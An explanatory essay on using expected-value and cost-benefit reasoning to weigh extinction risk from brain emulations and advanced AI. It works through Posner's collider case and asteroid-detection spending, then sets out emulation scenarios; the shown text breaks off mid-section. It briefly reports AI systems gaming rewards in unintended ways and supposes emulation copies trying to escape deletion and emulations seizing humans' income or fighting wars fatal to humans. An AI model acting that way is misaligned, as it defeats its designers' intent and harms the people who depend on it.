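# Expected-Value Reasoning About Extinction Risk from Brain Emulations and Advanced AI

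## Brain emulations, advanced AI and expected loss

Expected-value reasoning about extinction risk is a way to decide how much effort to put into preventing human extinction when it is possible but far from certain. One multiplies the probability of the loss by its size and compares the product with the cost of prevention. Writers on the subject have mostly considered nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI), but the same reasoning applies to brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a philosopher's survey of definitions, gives the usual conclusion that the possible catastrophes are so large that lowering their probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value. People who dispute this conclusion often define its terms differently or use different numbers in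 the calculation.

### Brain emulations and advanced AI

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Some writers call it an "upload" or an "em". In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford University, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning one brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and then running the model on suitable hardware.

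Present methods of scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how laboratories chemically fix the dead tissue, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with electron microscopes. Algorithms then trace each neuron from slice to slice while people correct the errors. The resulting wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how quickly each cell responds, so researchers also need recordings from living brains to set the model's parameters and later to check its behaviour.

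Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. Given inputs I, the state changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so even a perfect copy would diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise.

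Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, an AI system that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The "digital brain twins" in recent news stories are not emulations either. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of nearly 7,000 people, each made of 90 connected regions that researchers tuned to match brain scans, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

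Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a brain could be emulated from a database of its parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, without a theory of how it thinks. They consider it entirely possible that scientists could know every component and still not understand how the components produce intelligence or consciousness. If so, the first working emulation could arrive well before anyone can explain it.

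Advanced AI, by contrast, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks and is not copied from a brain. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, says that language models are brain simulators "in a sense" because they replicate some human behaviour, but that they do not process information with the brain's architecture. An advanced AI would also start with whatever its training had instilled, rather than with one person's memories, habits and motives, as a faithful emulation would.

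Brain emulations and advanced AI belong in one discussion because both are software. Raising and training a human specialist takes two or three decades, but duplicating an emulated one would require only copying a file and finding a computer to run it. If the emulation ran at ten times the speed of a biological brain, the copy would do a decade of work in a year. The same holds for an AI system of equal skill. A population of capable minds could therefore grow as fast as factories make computers, which is much faster than people have children. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the economic impact of "copyable brains" could be immense, and added that even low-probability events of such magnitude merit investigation, which is an expected-value argument. Copying would be cheap only once the technology was mature, however. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research body in Seattle, expects that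 a single human emulation would need something like an entire data centre.

As of late 2026, AI is advancing fast, while human brain emulation remains far off. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article describes it as "likely a few decades away", and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain will spend five years collecting data, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about the project's feasibility and use. Schons took up emulation research largely in the hope of making advanced AI safer, but he writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of this approach.

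### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction here means the death of all biological humans, whether or not software minds survive them. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. The broader term goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where it covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Greaves gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. The loss must be permanent. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover.

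Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe because it would ordinarily end those prospects for good, but emulations may be an exception. If every biological human died and billions of emulations lived on in computers, leading lives they enjoyed, that would be extinction as defined above. It may not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's wording, because intelligent life that began on Earth would survive and its potential might be intact. Greaves argues for a similar conclusion. She rejects a definition based on the human species because, from an impartial point of view, replacement by other beings need not be a catastrophe if they have what makes humans special. She takes this to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience (the capacity for well-being). She also allows that non-sentient AI could replace humanity without existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers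 of other beings whose lives went well.

That proviso matters a great deal. Nobody has shown that an emulation would be sentient, and someone who cares about humans in particular, or about the people who would have died, can reject the impartial point of view altogether. So an estimate of the probability of extinction cannot replace an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. The possibility of a permanent dictatorship adds only to the probability of existential catastrophe, while the possibility of a flourishing world of emulations without humans may add only to the probability of extinction.

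### Expected loss and risk reduction

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For example, if a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of burning down in any given year, the expected loss from fire is $200 a year. Expected value is a more general concept that covers all the possible outcomes of a choice. It is the sum of their values, each multiplied by its probability.

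A fire will cost the owner either the whole house or nothing, never $200. But an insurer that covers 100,000 such houses can expect about 50 fires and $20 million in claims a year, or $200 a house. If the insurer charges $300, many owners will still buy, because losing a home would hurt them far more than 100,000 times as much as losing four dollars. So it is ordinary to pay to guard against something that will probably not happen, and even to pay more than the expected loss.

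Extinction differs from a house fire in two ways. Insurance pays out after a fire, but nobody would be left to collect after extinction. Mitigation, meaning any measure intended to lower the probability of extinction, from safety research to delaying a technology, is therefore more like a sprinkler system than an insurance policy. There is also no pool of 100,000 humanities over which the losses could average out. If eight billion people face a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the expected loss is eight million lives, but eight million deaths is not a possible outcome. It is disputed whether expected loss is still the right guide to a gamble that happens only once.

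The sprinkler example also illustrates three quantities that people often confuse. Suppose sprinklers halve the annual chance of losing the house, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000.

- The level of the risk, before anyone does anything, is 0.05%.
- The share of the risk that the sprinklers remove is 50%.
- The risk reduction, the fall in the probability itself, is 0.025 percentage points.

Only the risk reduction, which is the level of the risk times the share removed, should be used to calculate the benefit. This gives 0.00025 × $400,000, or $100 a year. An owner who used the level of the risk instead would get $200 and pay up to twice what the sprinklers are worth, and one who used the 50% share would get $200,000.

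The same mistakes are easier to make about extinction, because nobody can check the answer against past records, as they can with fires. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates, and they count only the eight billion people alive today.

| Level of the risk | Share removed | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 8 million |
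| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 | 80,000 |

A large risk that people can barely influence may deserve no more money than a risk a tenth the size that they can do more to reduce. The claim that a programme "cuts extinction risk by 1%" is ambiguous. If the risk is 10%, the programme might lower it to 9.9% or to 9%, and the benefit is ten times as large in the second case. Estimates should also state the period they cover, because a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

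### The value of a statistical life

Comparing expected lives with a budget requires putting a monetary value on them. American regulators have for decades used the value of a statistical life, customarily rounded to about $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death that year, so the value of one statistical life is $10 million.

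Economists rarely have to rely on such questions alone, because they can also look at how much more employers have to pay, in general, for dangerous work. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death for an extra $1,000 a year, they implicitly value a statistical life at $10 million. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety equipment provide similar evidence. EPA's standard figure is based on 21 studies that compared wages with risks and five that asked people to state their preferences. It is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is now more than $10 million after inflation. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which adjusts its figure for prices and real incomes, gives $9.1 million for 2012, $10.2 million for 2017 and $14.2 million for 2025. The round figure of $10 million is therefore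 somewhat out of date, and a calculation that uses it will understate the benefits by current official standards.

EPA says the value of a statistical life does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual, and it has proposed dropping the term because it suggests being forced to choose between your money and your life. Someone who gives up $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $10 million. EPA (2024) notes in its guidelines for economic analysis that the policies regulators assess make marginal changes to relatively small risks, usually up to 1 in 1,000 per year. Analysts add these changes up over everyone affected.

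A small fall in the probability of extinction fits that range, since it lowers each living person's risk of death by the same amount. But the pattern of deaths is different. A pollutant that kills 1 person in 100,000 every year leaves the other 99,999 alive, whereas with a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, most probably nobody dies, but otherwise everyone does and there are no later generations. Individual willingness to pay for one's own safety does not measure the loss of those generations.

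## The argument for mitigation and what rejecting it requires

The argument for mitigation does not depend on extinction being likely. Beckstead, Singer and Wage point out that no sane person would dismiss a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown. They conclude that people should reduce the risk of a catastrophic outcome whenever they can do so at an acceptable cost. For brain emulations and advanced AI, the argument has five premises.

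1. There is a non-negligible probability, p, that brain emulations or advanced AI will cause human extinction.
2. Some available measure would remove a share, f, of that risk.
3. Extinction would be an enormous loss, L.
4. The measure would cost little, C.
5. We should take a measure when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

The conclusion is that we should take the measure. But "non-negligible", "enormous" and "little" are too vague to establish it, because a small chance of removing part of an enormous loss can still be worth less than a small cost. The conclusion follows only if

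p × f × L > C.

The risk reduction is p × f, and multiplying it by L gives the expected benefit. The first four premises provide the numbers and the fifth is a rule for choosing, so someone could accept every number and still reject the conclusion.

A measure that meets the condition is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best measure or the right size. Suppose a $30 billion programme as a whole meets the condition easily, but the first $5 billion achieves nearly all the risk reduction. Most of the other $25 billion is then wasted.

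### Posner's particle accelerator

The same comparison is familiar in American negligence law. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people should be liable for an accident if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and law professor, applied this reasoning to the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), where he examined asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, reports that Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were still decades of scientific advance away.

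The accelerator in Posner's calculation was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which opened in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it met into more of itself until the Earth was a sphere about 100 metres across.

- The loss would be $600 trillion. This is six billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people who would never live, at $50,000 per life.
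- The probability is 1 in 10 million per year, so the expected loss is $60 million a year. Over ten years of operation, with later losses discounted at 3% a year, it comes to about $500 million.
- The collider costs $1.7 billion and produces benefits of $250 million a year, which leaves a net gain of about $400 million if one ignores the risk.
- Subtracting the risk turns the gain into a net loss of about $100 million, so nobody should run the collider.

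The measure in this case is to leave the collider switched off. That removes all of the risk, so f is 1, and C is the $400 million of net benefit that society gives up.

Parson shows how easily the answer changes. If the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider is not worth building even if it is perfectly safe. If the probability is 1 in 500 million per year, the upper limit that a team at the European laboratory CERN calculated, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is worth building. The answer also depends on the period the probability covers. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper, gives Posner's odds as 1 in 10 million for the whole decade. On that reading, the expected loss would be about $60 million, and the collider would again be worth building.

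The value of $50,000 per life is even odder. Posner accepted the usual figure of several million dollars but cut it a hundredfold for risks of death below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. Each expected death should not be valued less just because people may well pay less to avoid a smaller risk. With a conventional value of life, the expected loss from the collider would be 40 to 100 times as large, or roughly $20 billion to $50 billion.

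Posner got his probability by interpolating between upper limits from two teams of physicists. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, explains that these limits are based on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or turning stars into strange matter at any noticeable rate. This evidence limits how high the risk can be, but it is equally compatible with a risk of zero, as current physics predicts. The Harvard physicists whom Hemel consulted all rejected Posner's fear, and one of them called the risk "for all intents and purposes, zero". If p is zero, the expected loss is zero however large L is.

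Kent still thought the limits themselves offered too little reassurance. One team's main limit was 1 in 50 million over ten years, which, with six billion people alive, allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. His argument is a good reason to look for better evidence before running the experiment, but it does not justify treating the limit as the probability, as Posner's calculation came close to doing. The true expected loss could be anywhere between zero and the figure calculated from the limit.

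Posner also ran the calculation in reverse. If a government spends C a year to avoid a loss L, then C ÷ L is the annual probability at which the spending equals the expected loss. In The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability*, he complained that NASA, the US space agency, spent only $4 million of a budget of more than $10 billion on mapping dangerous asteroids. Dividing $4 million by his $600 trillion gives about 1 in 150 million, which is not far from the estimated frequency of impacts by asteroids 10 kilometres wide, so by this test the spending was about right. But he also considered a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life the loss is $3 quadrillion ($3,000 trillion), and the implied probability is 1 in 750 million, whereas the estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that the government should spend more. (His sliding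 value of life also made killing a quarter of humanity five times as costly as killing everyone.)

This reverse calculation leaves out f. Parson notes that if nothing can reduce the probability of a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however likely the catastrophe is. More generally, he says, if each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by a%, the best budget is a × P × L, where P is the probability that remains at that level of spending. If a is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the remaining expected loss. Posner's test gives the right budget only when a is 1.

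### Matheny and the asteroids

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) applied cost-effectiveness analysis to extinction, using asteroid impacts as its example. He argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction is very unlikely, because it would save all future human lives. But he did not need those lives to justify a large budget. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway, ordinary values of a statistical life would warrant spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence.

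Sums of this size are easy to reach. Parson puts the expected toll from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the largest and rarest impacts. At $10 million per life, that is an expected loss of $10 billion to $100 billion a year, though a defence would be worth that much only if it worked perfectly. The astronomer Martin Rees used the same kind of reasoning to justify spending $1 billion a year. According to Boslough (2019), Rees assumed an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, a value of a few million dollars per life, and a further loss equal to ten years of world output. Two people using the same method can therefore recommend budgets that differ by a factor of 16 or more, though even Rees's smaller figure is 250 times what NASA was spending when Posner complained.

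Spending on asteroid detection has since risen, and Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, used the actual spending to update Matheny's estimate. He divides the cost by the expected number of lives saved, which is the probability of an impact multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause and the chance that early detection would avert them. The search for large asteroids had cost about $600 million. Before it began, the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide was about 1 in 5,000 per century, and such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people. Newberry had little evidence about whether detection would help, so he assumed a 1 in 20 chance. On these figures, the search cost about $31,600 per expected life saved, compared with the roughly $9 million at which American agencies valued a statistical life.

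The 1 in 20 is the weakest number in this calculation, but it hardly affects the conclusion. Without the search, the expected toll was 380,000 deaths, a loss of about $3.4 trillion at $9 million per death. A $600 million programme is worth its cost if it has at least a 1 in 5,700 chance of averting those deaths. Newberry's guess could therefore be almost 300 times too high and the search would still have been worth funding.

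The search also improved the estimate of the risk. Astronomers found nearly all the large asteroids and none on a collision course, which lowered the estimated probability of an impact in the next century from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. Newberry calculates that spending another $1.2 billion to eliminate the remaining risk would cost about $75,000 per expected life saved. That is more than twice as much as before, but still far below $9 million. Researchers can't do a comparable survey for dangerous AI systems or emulations, so the probabilities of those risks are much harder to estimate.

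### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the American government counts only the deaths of the 340 million people living in the United States, values each life at $10 million, and gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. L is then $3.4 quadrillion. A $30 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by $30 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion, or about 1 in 113,000.

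That figure is a reduction in risk, so the break-even probability also depends on how well the programme works. If the programme removes a tenth of the risk, the risk must be at least 1 in 11,300 for it to break even. If the risk is 1%, the programme fails to break even only if it removes less than about 0.09% of that risk, leaving it above 0.9991%.

| | $30 billion programme | $300 billion programme |
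|---|---|---|
| Cost per American | $88 | $882 |
| Break-even risk reduction | 1 in 113,000 | 1 in 11,300 |
| Break-even probability if the programme removes a tenth of the risk | 1 in 11,300 | 1 in 1,130 |
| Break-even share removed if the risk is 1% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The total of $3.4 quadrillion is a convenient way of adding up many small exchanges of money for lower risk. Nobody could pay that sum, which is roughly a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year, but the calculation does not require anyone to. At break-even, each American would give up $88 for the $30 billion programme and lower their own risk of death by 1 in 113,000. This is nearly the same exchange as in EPA's example, where people pay $100 each to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000.

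The cost and the risk must cover the same period. Posner (2006) argues in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, for example, that the annual cost of protection against tsunamis has to be compared with the annual expected loss. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% over a century, spread evenly, and the programme removes a tenth of it. If a single payment of $30 billion achieves this for the whole century, the expected benefit is $3.4 trillion, or 113 times the cost. But if the government has to spend $30 billion every year to keep the risk down, each payment removes a tenth of an annual risk of about 0.01%, which is worth $34 billion, only slightly more than the payment.

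### What an objector must assume

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* suggests several reasons why analysts had neglected the subject. They may have thought extinction impossible, inevitable or beyond our control, considered it unimportant compared with other social problems, or found the methodological and philosophical difficulties too great to overcome. These reasons correspond to doubts about p, f, L and the decision rule. The remaining objection is that mitigation costs too much.

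Rejecting mitigation requires more than the claim that extinction is unlikely. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, Posner gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people about once a century. It is unlikely in any given year, but it kills an average of 2,500 people a year, and it would be foolish to ignore a cheap way of saving most of them. In the worked example, a programme that costs a single payment of $30 billion removes a tenth of a 1% risk. The expected benefit is 113 times the cost, so an objector who disputes only one of the numbers has to change it by a factor of more than 113.

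An objector who disputes the probability must hold that it is below 1 in 11,300, which means being more than 99.99% sure that neither emulations nor advanced AI will cause extinction in the period concerned. People are reasonably this sure of many things, and physicists were even surer about the collider because well-tested theories ruled out the disaster. But the objector needs a comparably strong reason. An objector cannot tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000 just by noting that extinction has never happened or by feeling that the idea is far-fetched.

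Someone else may accept that there is a risk but doubt that the programme would reduce it. For this objection to succeed, the programme would have to remove less than about 0.09% of the risk, which is possible. Researchers might spend $30 billion on the wrong problem or solve the right one too late, or the people building the technology might ignore their results. The programme could also backfire, perhaps by speeding up a dangerous technology. Suppose it has a 90% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 10% chance of increasing it by nine-tenths. It would then probably help, but its expected effect on the risk would be zero.

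The cost would have to be more than $3.4 trillion, not $30 billion. A research budget is unlikely to be wrong by that much, but government spending may be a small part of the total cost. Posner wanted to reduce the risk of bioterrorism partly through greater police powers and restrictions on science, and Parson criticises him for leaving the loss of civil liberties out of his costs. Similarly, a law that delayed advanced AI might cost the government little to pass but deprive everyone of cures and cheaper goods for years.

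An objector who wants to defeat the programme by lowering the estimated loss must value each American life at less than $88,000. Posner's $50,000 would be low enough, but he reserved it for risks of death below one in a million, and a risk of 1% is far above that. A better argument is that people's willingness to pay for small improvements in their own safety is the wrong measure of a whole society's value. This may be true, but correcting it could raise the figure as easily as lower it. An objector might also say that surviving emulations would make up for the deaths of biological humans. To defeat the programme, the emulations would have to make up for more than 99% of the loss, and the people who would die have good reason to disagree that they could.

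Finally, one can accept all the numbers but reject the expected-value rule. Kent reports that Alvaro de Rujula, the leader of the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability of catastrophe by the world's population. Kent replies that multiplying, if anything, gives catastrophes too little weight, because people are usually averse to risk and would pay extra to avoid a small chance of a huge loss. Rejecting the rule is therefore not enough to defeat the programme, since a government that gave the worst outcomes more weight than expected value does would spend more. The objector also has to defend a particular alternative, such as ignoring probabilities below some threshold, which would have to be very high to exclude a risk of 1%.

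### Combining moderate doubts

Few critics would make any assumption as extreme as these, but they may not need to. Suppose a critic thinks that each of three estimates is too favourable by a factor of five. The risk is 0.2% instead of 1%, the programme removes 2% of it instead of 10%, and the cost is $150 billion instead of $30 billion. The expected benefit is then 0.002 × 0.02 × $3.4 quadrillion, or $136 billion, which is less than the cost. With only one of these changes, the benefit would still be more than 20 times the cost, and with two it would be more than four times the cost. All three together reduce the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 125. If the original cost estimate is $300 billion, a factor of 2.3 on each estimate is enough to make the cost exceed the benefit.

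I expect many sceptics hold such a combination of doubts, even if they usually argue about only one premise at a time. An advocate who shows that each doubt fails on its own has not answered the combination.

The critic has to use average values, not merely possible ones. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should put it at about 0.5%, so the possibility of a much lower risk only halves the estimate. Some corrections also favour the programme. The example gives no weight to the billions of people outside the United States or to anyone not yet born, and including them would raise L.

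Multiplying the average risk by the average effect of mitigation can also mislead if the two are correlated. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, the risk is 1.9% and the programme removes 1% of it. If it is easy, the risk is 0.1% and the programme removes 19% of it. The programme reduces the risk by 0.019 percentage points in either case, but multiplying the average risk (1%) by the average share removed (10%) gives 0.1 points, more than five times as much. If the most dangerous technologies are also the hardest to make safe, multiplying separate estimates of p and f will exaggerate the benefit.

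### Imagined catastrophes

An argument of this form can seem to justify spending on protection against any catastrophe someone might invent. Suppose someone proposes a $30 billion array of lasers to defend the Earth against an alien fleet. The proposer says that nobody can prove the chance of an attack this century is below 1 in 10,000, and that the lasers might remove a tenth of the risk. The expected benefit is then $34 billion, which exceeds the cost.

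The argument's first problem is its probability estimate. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is not a reasonable estimate just because we cannot rule it out, just as the physicists' upper limits were not estimates of the danger from the collider. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the probabilities of all the different ways it could first happen cannot add up to more than 1. If someone can imagine a million of them, their average probability is at most one in a million, and we need evidence to give a particular one a higher probability. For asteroids, we have craters and can count the asteroids still in orbit. For advanced AI, there is some evidence of a relevant mechanism. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes, for example, recorded cases of systems earning rewards in ways their designers did not intend. The evidence about brain emulations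 is more indirect because nobody has yet run a human one.

The lasers also have no known effect. Engineers understand how a telescope finds an asteroid and how early warning might help, but they know nothing about the ships they would be shooting at. The array might provoke a fleet that would otherwise have passed by. If there is no more reason to expect help than harm, the two possibilities cancel and f is zero on average. Kent considers a similar reply about the collider, whose results had some small chance of leading to a discovery that would save many lives, and accepts that this could offset part of the risk. But possibilities do not cancel just because one can imagine both. A telescope could conceivably cause a disaster, but there is a much better case that it would help prevent one.

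Posner's use of the method in 2004 to discuss preventive war is a harder case, because hostile states do exist and armies do know how to attack them. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) quotes his example, in which an adversary has a 0.5 probability of attacking later and would inflict a cost of 100, for an expected cost of 50. On these figures, a war that costs less than 50 and is sure to remove the threat is worth starting. But wars often cost more than governments expect and can create new enemies. The blog objects to how confidently Posner assigns probabilities to support a policy. The condition p × f × L > C is still correct in this case, provided that f includes the chance of making things worse and C includes the people the war would kill, but a government that wants a war can always make up a probability that satisfies it.

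Even honest estimates may support more programmes than a society can afford. A thousand programmes of $30 billion would cost $30 trillion, or about $88,000 for every American, and the prices people pay for small improvements in safety are little evidence of what they would give up at that point. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that deciding which of several possible catastrophes to avert is not straightforward. A society has to compare the programmes with one another and with other uses of the money, such as hospitals. A search for asteroids might do well in such a comparison, but the lasers would do badly.

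A limited budget is no help, however, if advocates can make L as large as they like. RealClearScience reports a calculation that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each, for a total of $150 quintillion, and concludes that it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike, more than nine times the size of the world economy. The calculation implies a probability of 1 in 200,000 per year, which is hundreds of times the rate Parson gives for impacts large enough to kill most or all people. But even at Parson's rate, the budget would be $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year for one very rare event. With a large enough L, even the lasers could rank above the hospitals, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The $30 billion example avoids this problem by counting only Americans alive today, so its result depends on p and f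 being reasonably large.

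## How brain emulations could lead to extinction, and what would lower that risk

Very few people want humanity to die out, so a faithful copy of a person would probably not want it either. Most of the danger therefore comes from what could happen after the first successful copy. Emulations might become so cheap and numerous that humans could not earn a living, or groups of loyal copies might fight wars that humans could not survive. People might alter emulated minds until little of the original character remained, or fight over the computers that run them. Emulation research could also help developers build advanced AI long before anyone had emulated a person.

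### Displacement

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which emulations dominate the economy. Ordinary competition is enough to produce it. As long as a skilled emulation earns more than the rent on its computer, someone can profit by running another copy. Each new copy competes for jobs and computers, so wages fall and rents rise until the two are equal. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that an emulation's wage would then cover its hardware and little else, and that for most jobs this would be less than a human needs to survive. Meanwhile, the economy might double every few weeks.

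In *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, published in Scientific American, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, summarises what happens to humans in Hanson's book. Some live at the margins on income from investments in emulation companies, and everyone else dies out. This would be a disaster but not extinction. Baum finds even that too optimistic. He expects emulations much smarter than humans to find a way to take the investors' income too, after which humans would go extinct unless the emulations chose to support them.

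Falling wages alone would not cause extinction. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 invested at the economy's rate of growth would become about $4 million in a year, so a human with a tiny shareholding could still buy food unless its price rose just as fast. Baum's reply therefore depends on emulations taking humans' investments, and he does not explain how they would do it. Hanson partly answers this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that emulations would need enforceable property rights to protect themselves from theft and even enslavement by one another. Courts that enforced these rights could also protect human shareholders. But emulations could exclude humans from the law's protection, as human conquerors have often done to the people they conquered.

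The first emulations would be far too expensive to displace anyone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with extensive help from an AI model, estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 of the processors now used for AI and cost roughly $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, the work a human does in an hour would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. If the price of computing halved every two years, emulations would take 11 to 15 years to match that professional's wage, and longer to undercut the wages people need to live on. By then, AI systems might be doing the same work for much less, in which case they would displace both humans and emulations.

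Governments could give everyone a share in land or computing companies while humans still control the law. This would help most with the poverty in Hanson's scenario, but it would do little in Baum's, because the emulations would take the shares as well.

### Superorganisms

Shulman's paper is about what he calls superorganisms, groups of copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. In his first example, an employer saves an emulated worker at her most alert, starts a fresh copy for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. The copies would never be tired or bored, and output might rise severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A copy that cared only about itself would try to escape, but one that identified with the other copies might regard deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. People who think this way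 may not be rare, since in a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

A superorganism could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best, and delete the rest. It could test its members' loyalty in staged situations and keep them loyal by resetting each copy to its original saved state before experience changed its mind. When a copy's wages barely cover the cost of the computer it runs on, a modestly more productive group can outbid all the others, which then cannot afford to keep running. A country could ban the practice, but the ban might not last long if a rival's economy were doubling every few weeks.

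Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, this is a strong deterrent. Members of a superorganism would see the deaths as a temporary loss of hardware, because they could restore the missing copies on computers captured in the war. Shulman does not extend the example to biological humans, who have no saved copies. A war that a superorganism considered worth fighting could kill every human in both countries, and fallout, famine or an engineered disease might kill all the humans elsewhere.

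In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that loyalty of this kind would extend so far. Evolution and human institutions have produced close agreement about values within a single brain or a small team, but much less within a nation. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind, so a group that kept returning to the same saved state would lose much of its ability to innovate. Hanson thinks contracts could achieve most of the same gains, since a copy could agree before its creation how long it would run and with what resources. He expects teams of emulations to be somewhat larger than human ones, but not the size of a civilisation. Smaller teams would make the war less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because a single government or army of copies might be enough to start one.

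The same loyalty could also prevent wars. Treaties on dangerous technology often fail because neither side can inspect the other without learning its military secrets. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of trusted copies from each side. The copies would send only short, public messages and regularly return to a saved state, so they could report a violation but carry no other information home. But equally reliable copies could also staff the police of a permanent dictatorship, with one officer for every other resident. Shulman thinks our best chance may be to select, test and cultivate the first emulations for benevolence, since later ones may descend from them. This would cost little compared with scanning a brain, but the people who choose the first volunteers would have to care about character as well as productivity.

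### Altered minds

People can rely on an emulation to have human values only while its mind stays close to a human one, but there would be strong reasons to change that mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, the AI safety researcher Anna Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can improve one part without disturbing others. But evolution improved brains without understanding them, and people could do the same much faster with software. They could make a thousand copies of an emulation, change each one slightly, test which solves problems best, and repeat with the winner.

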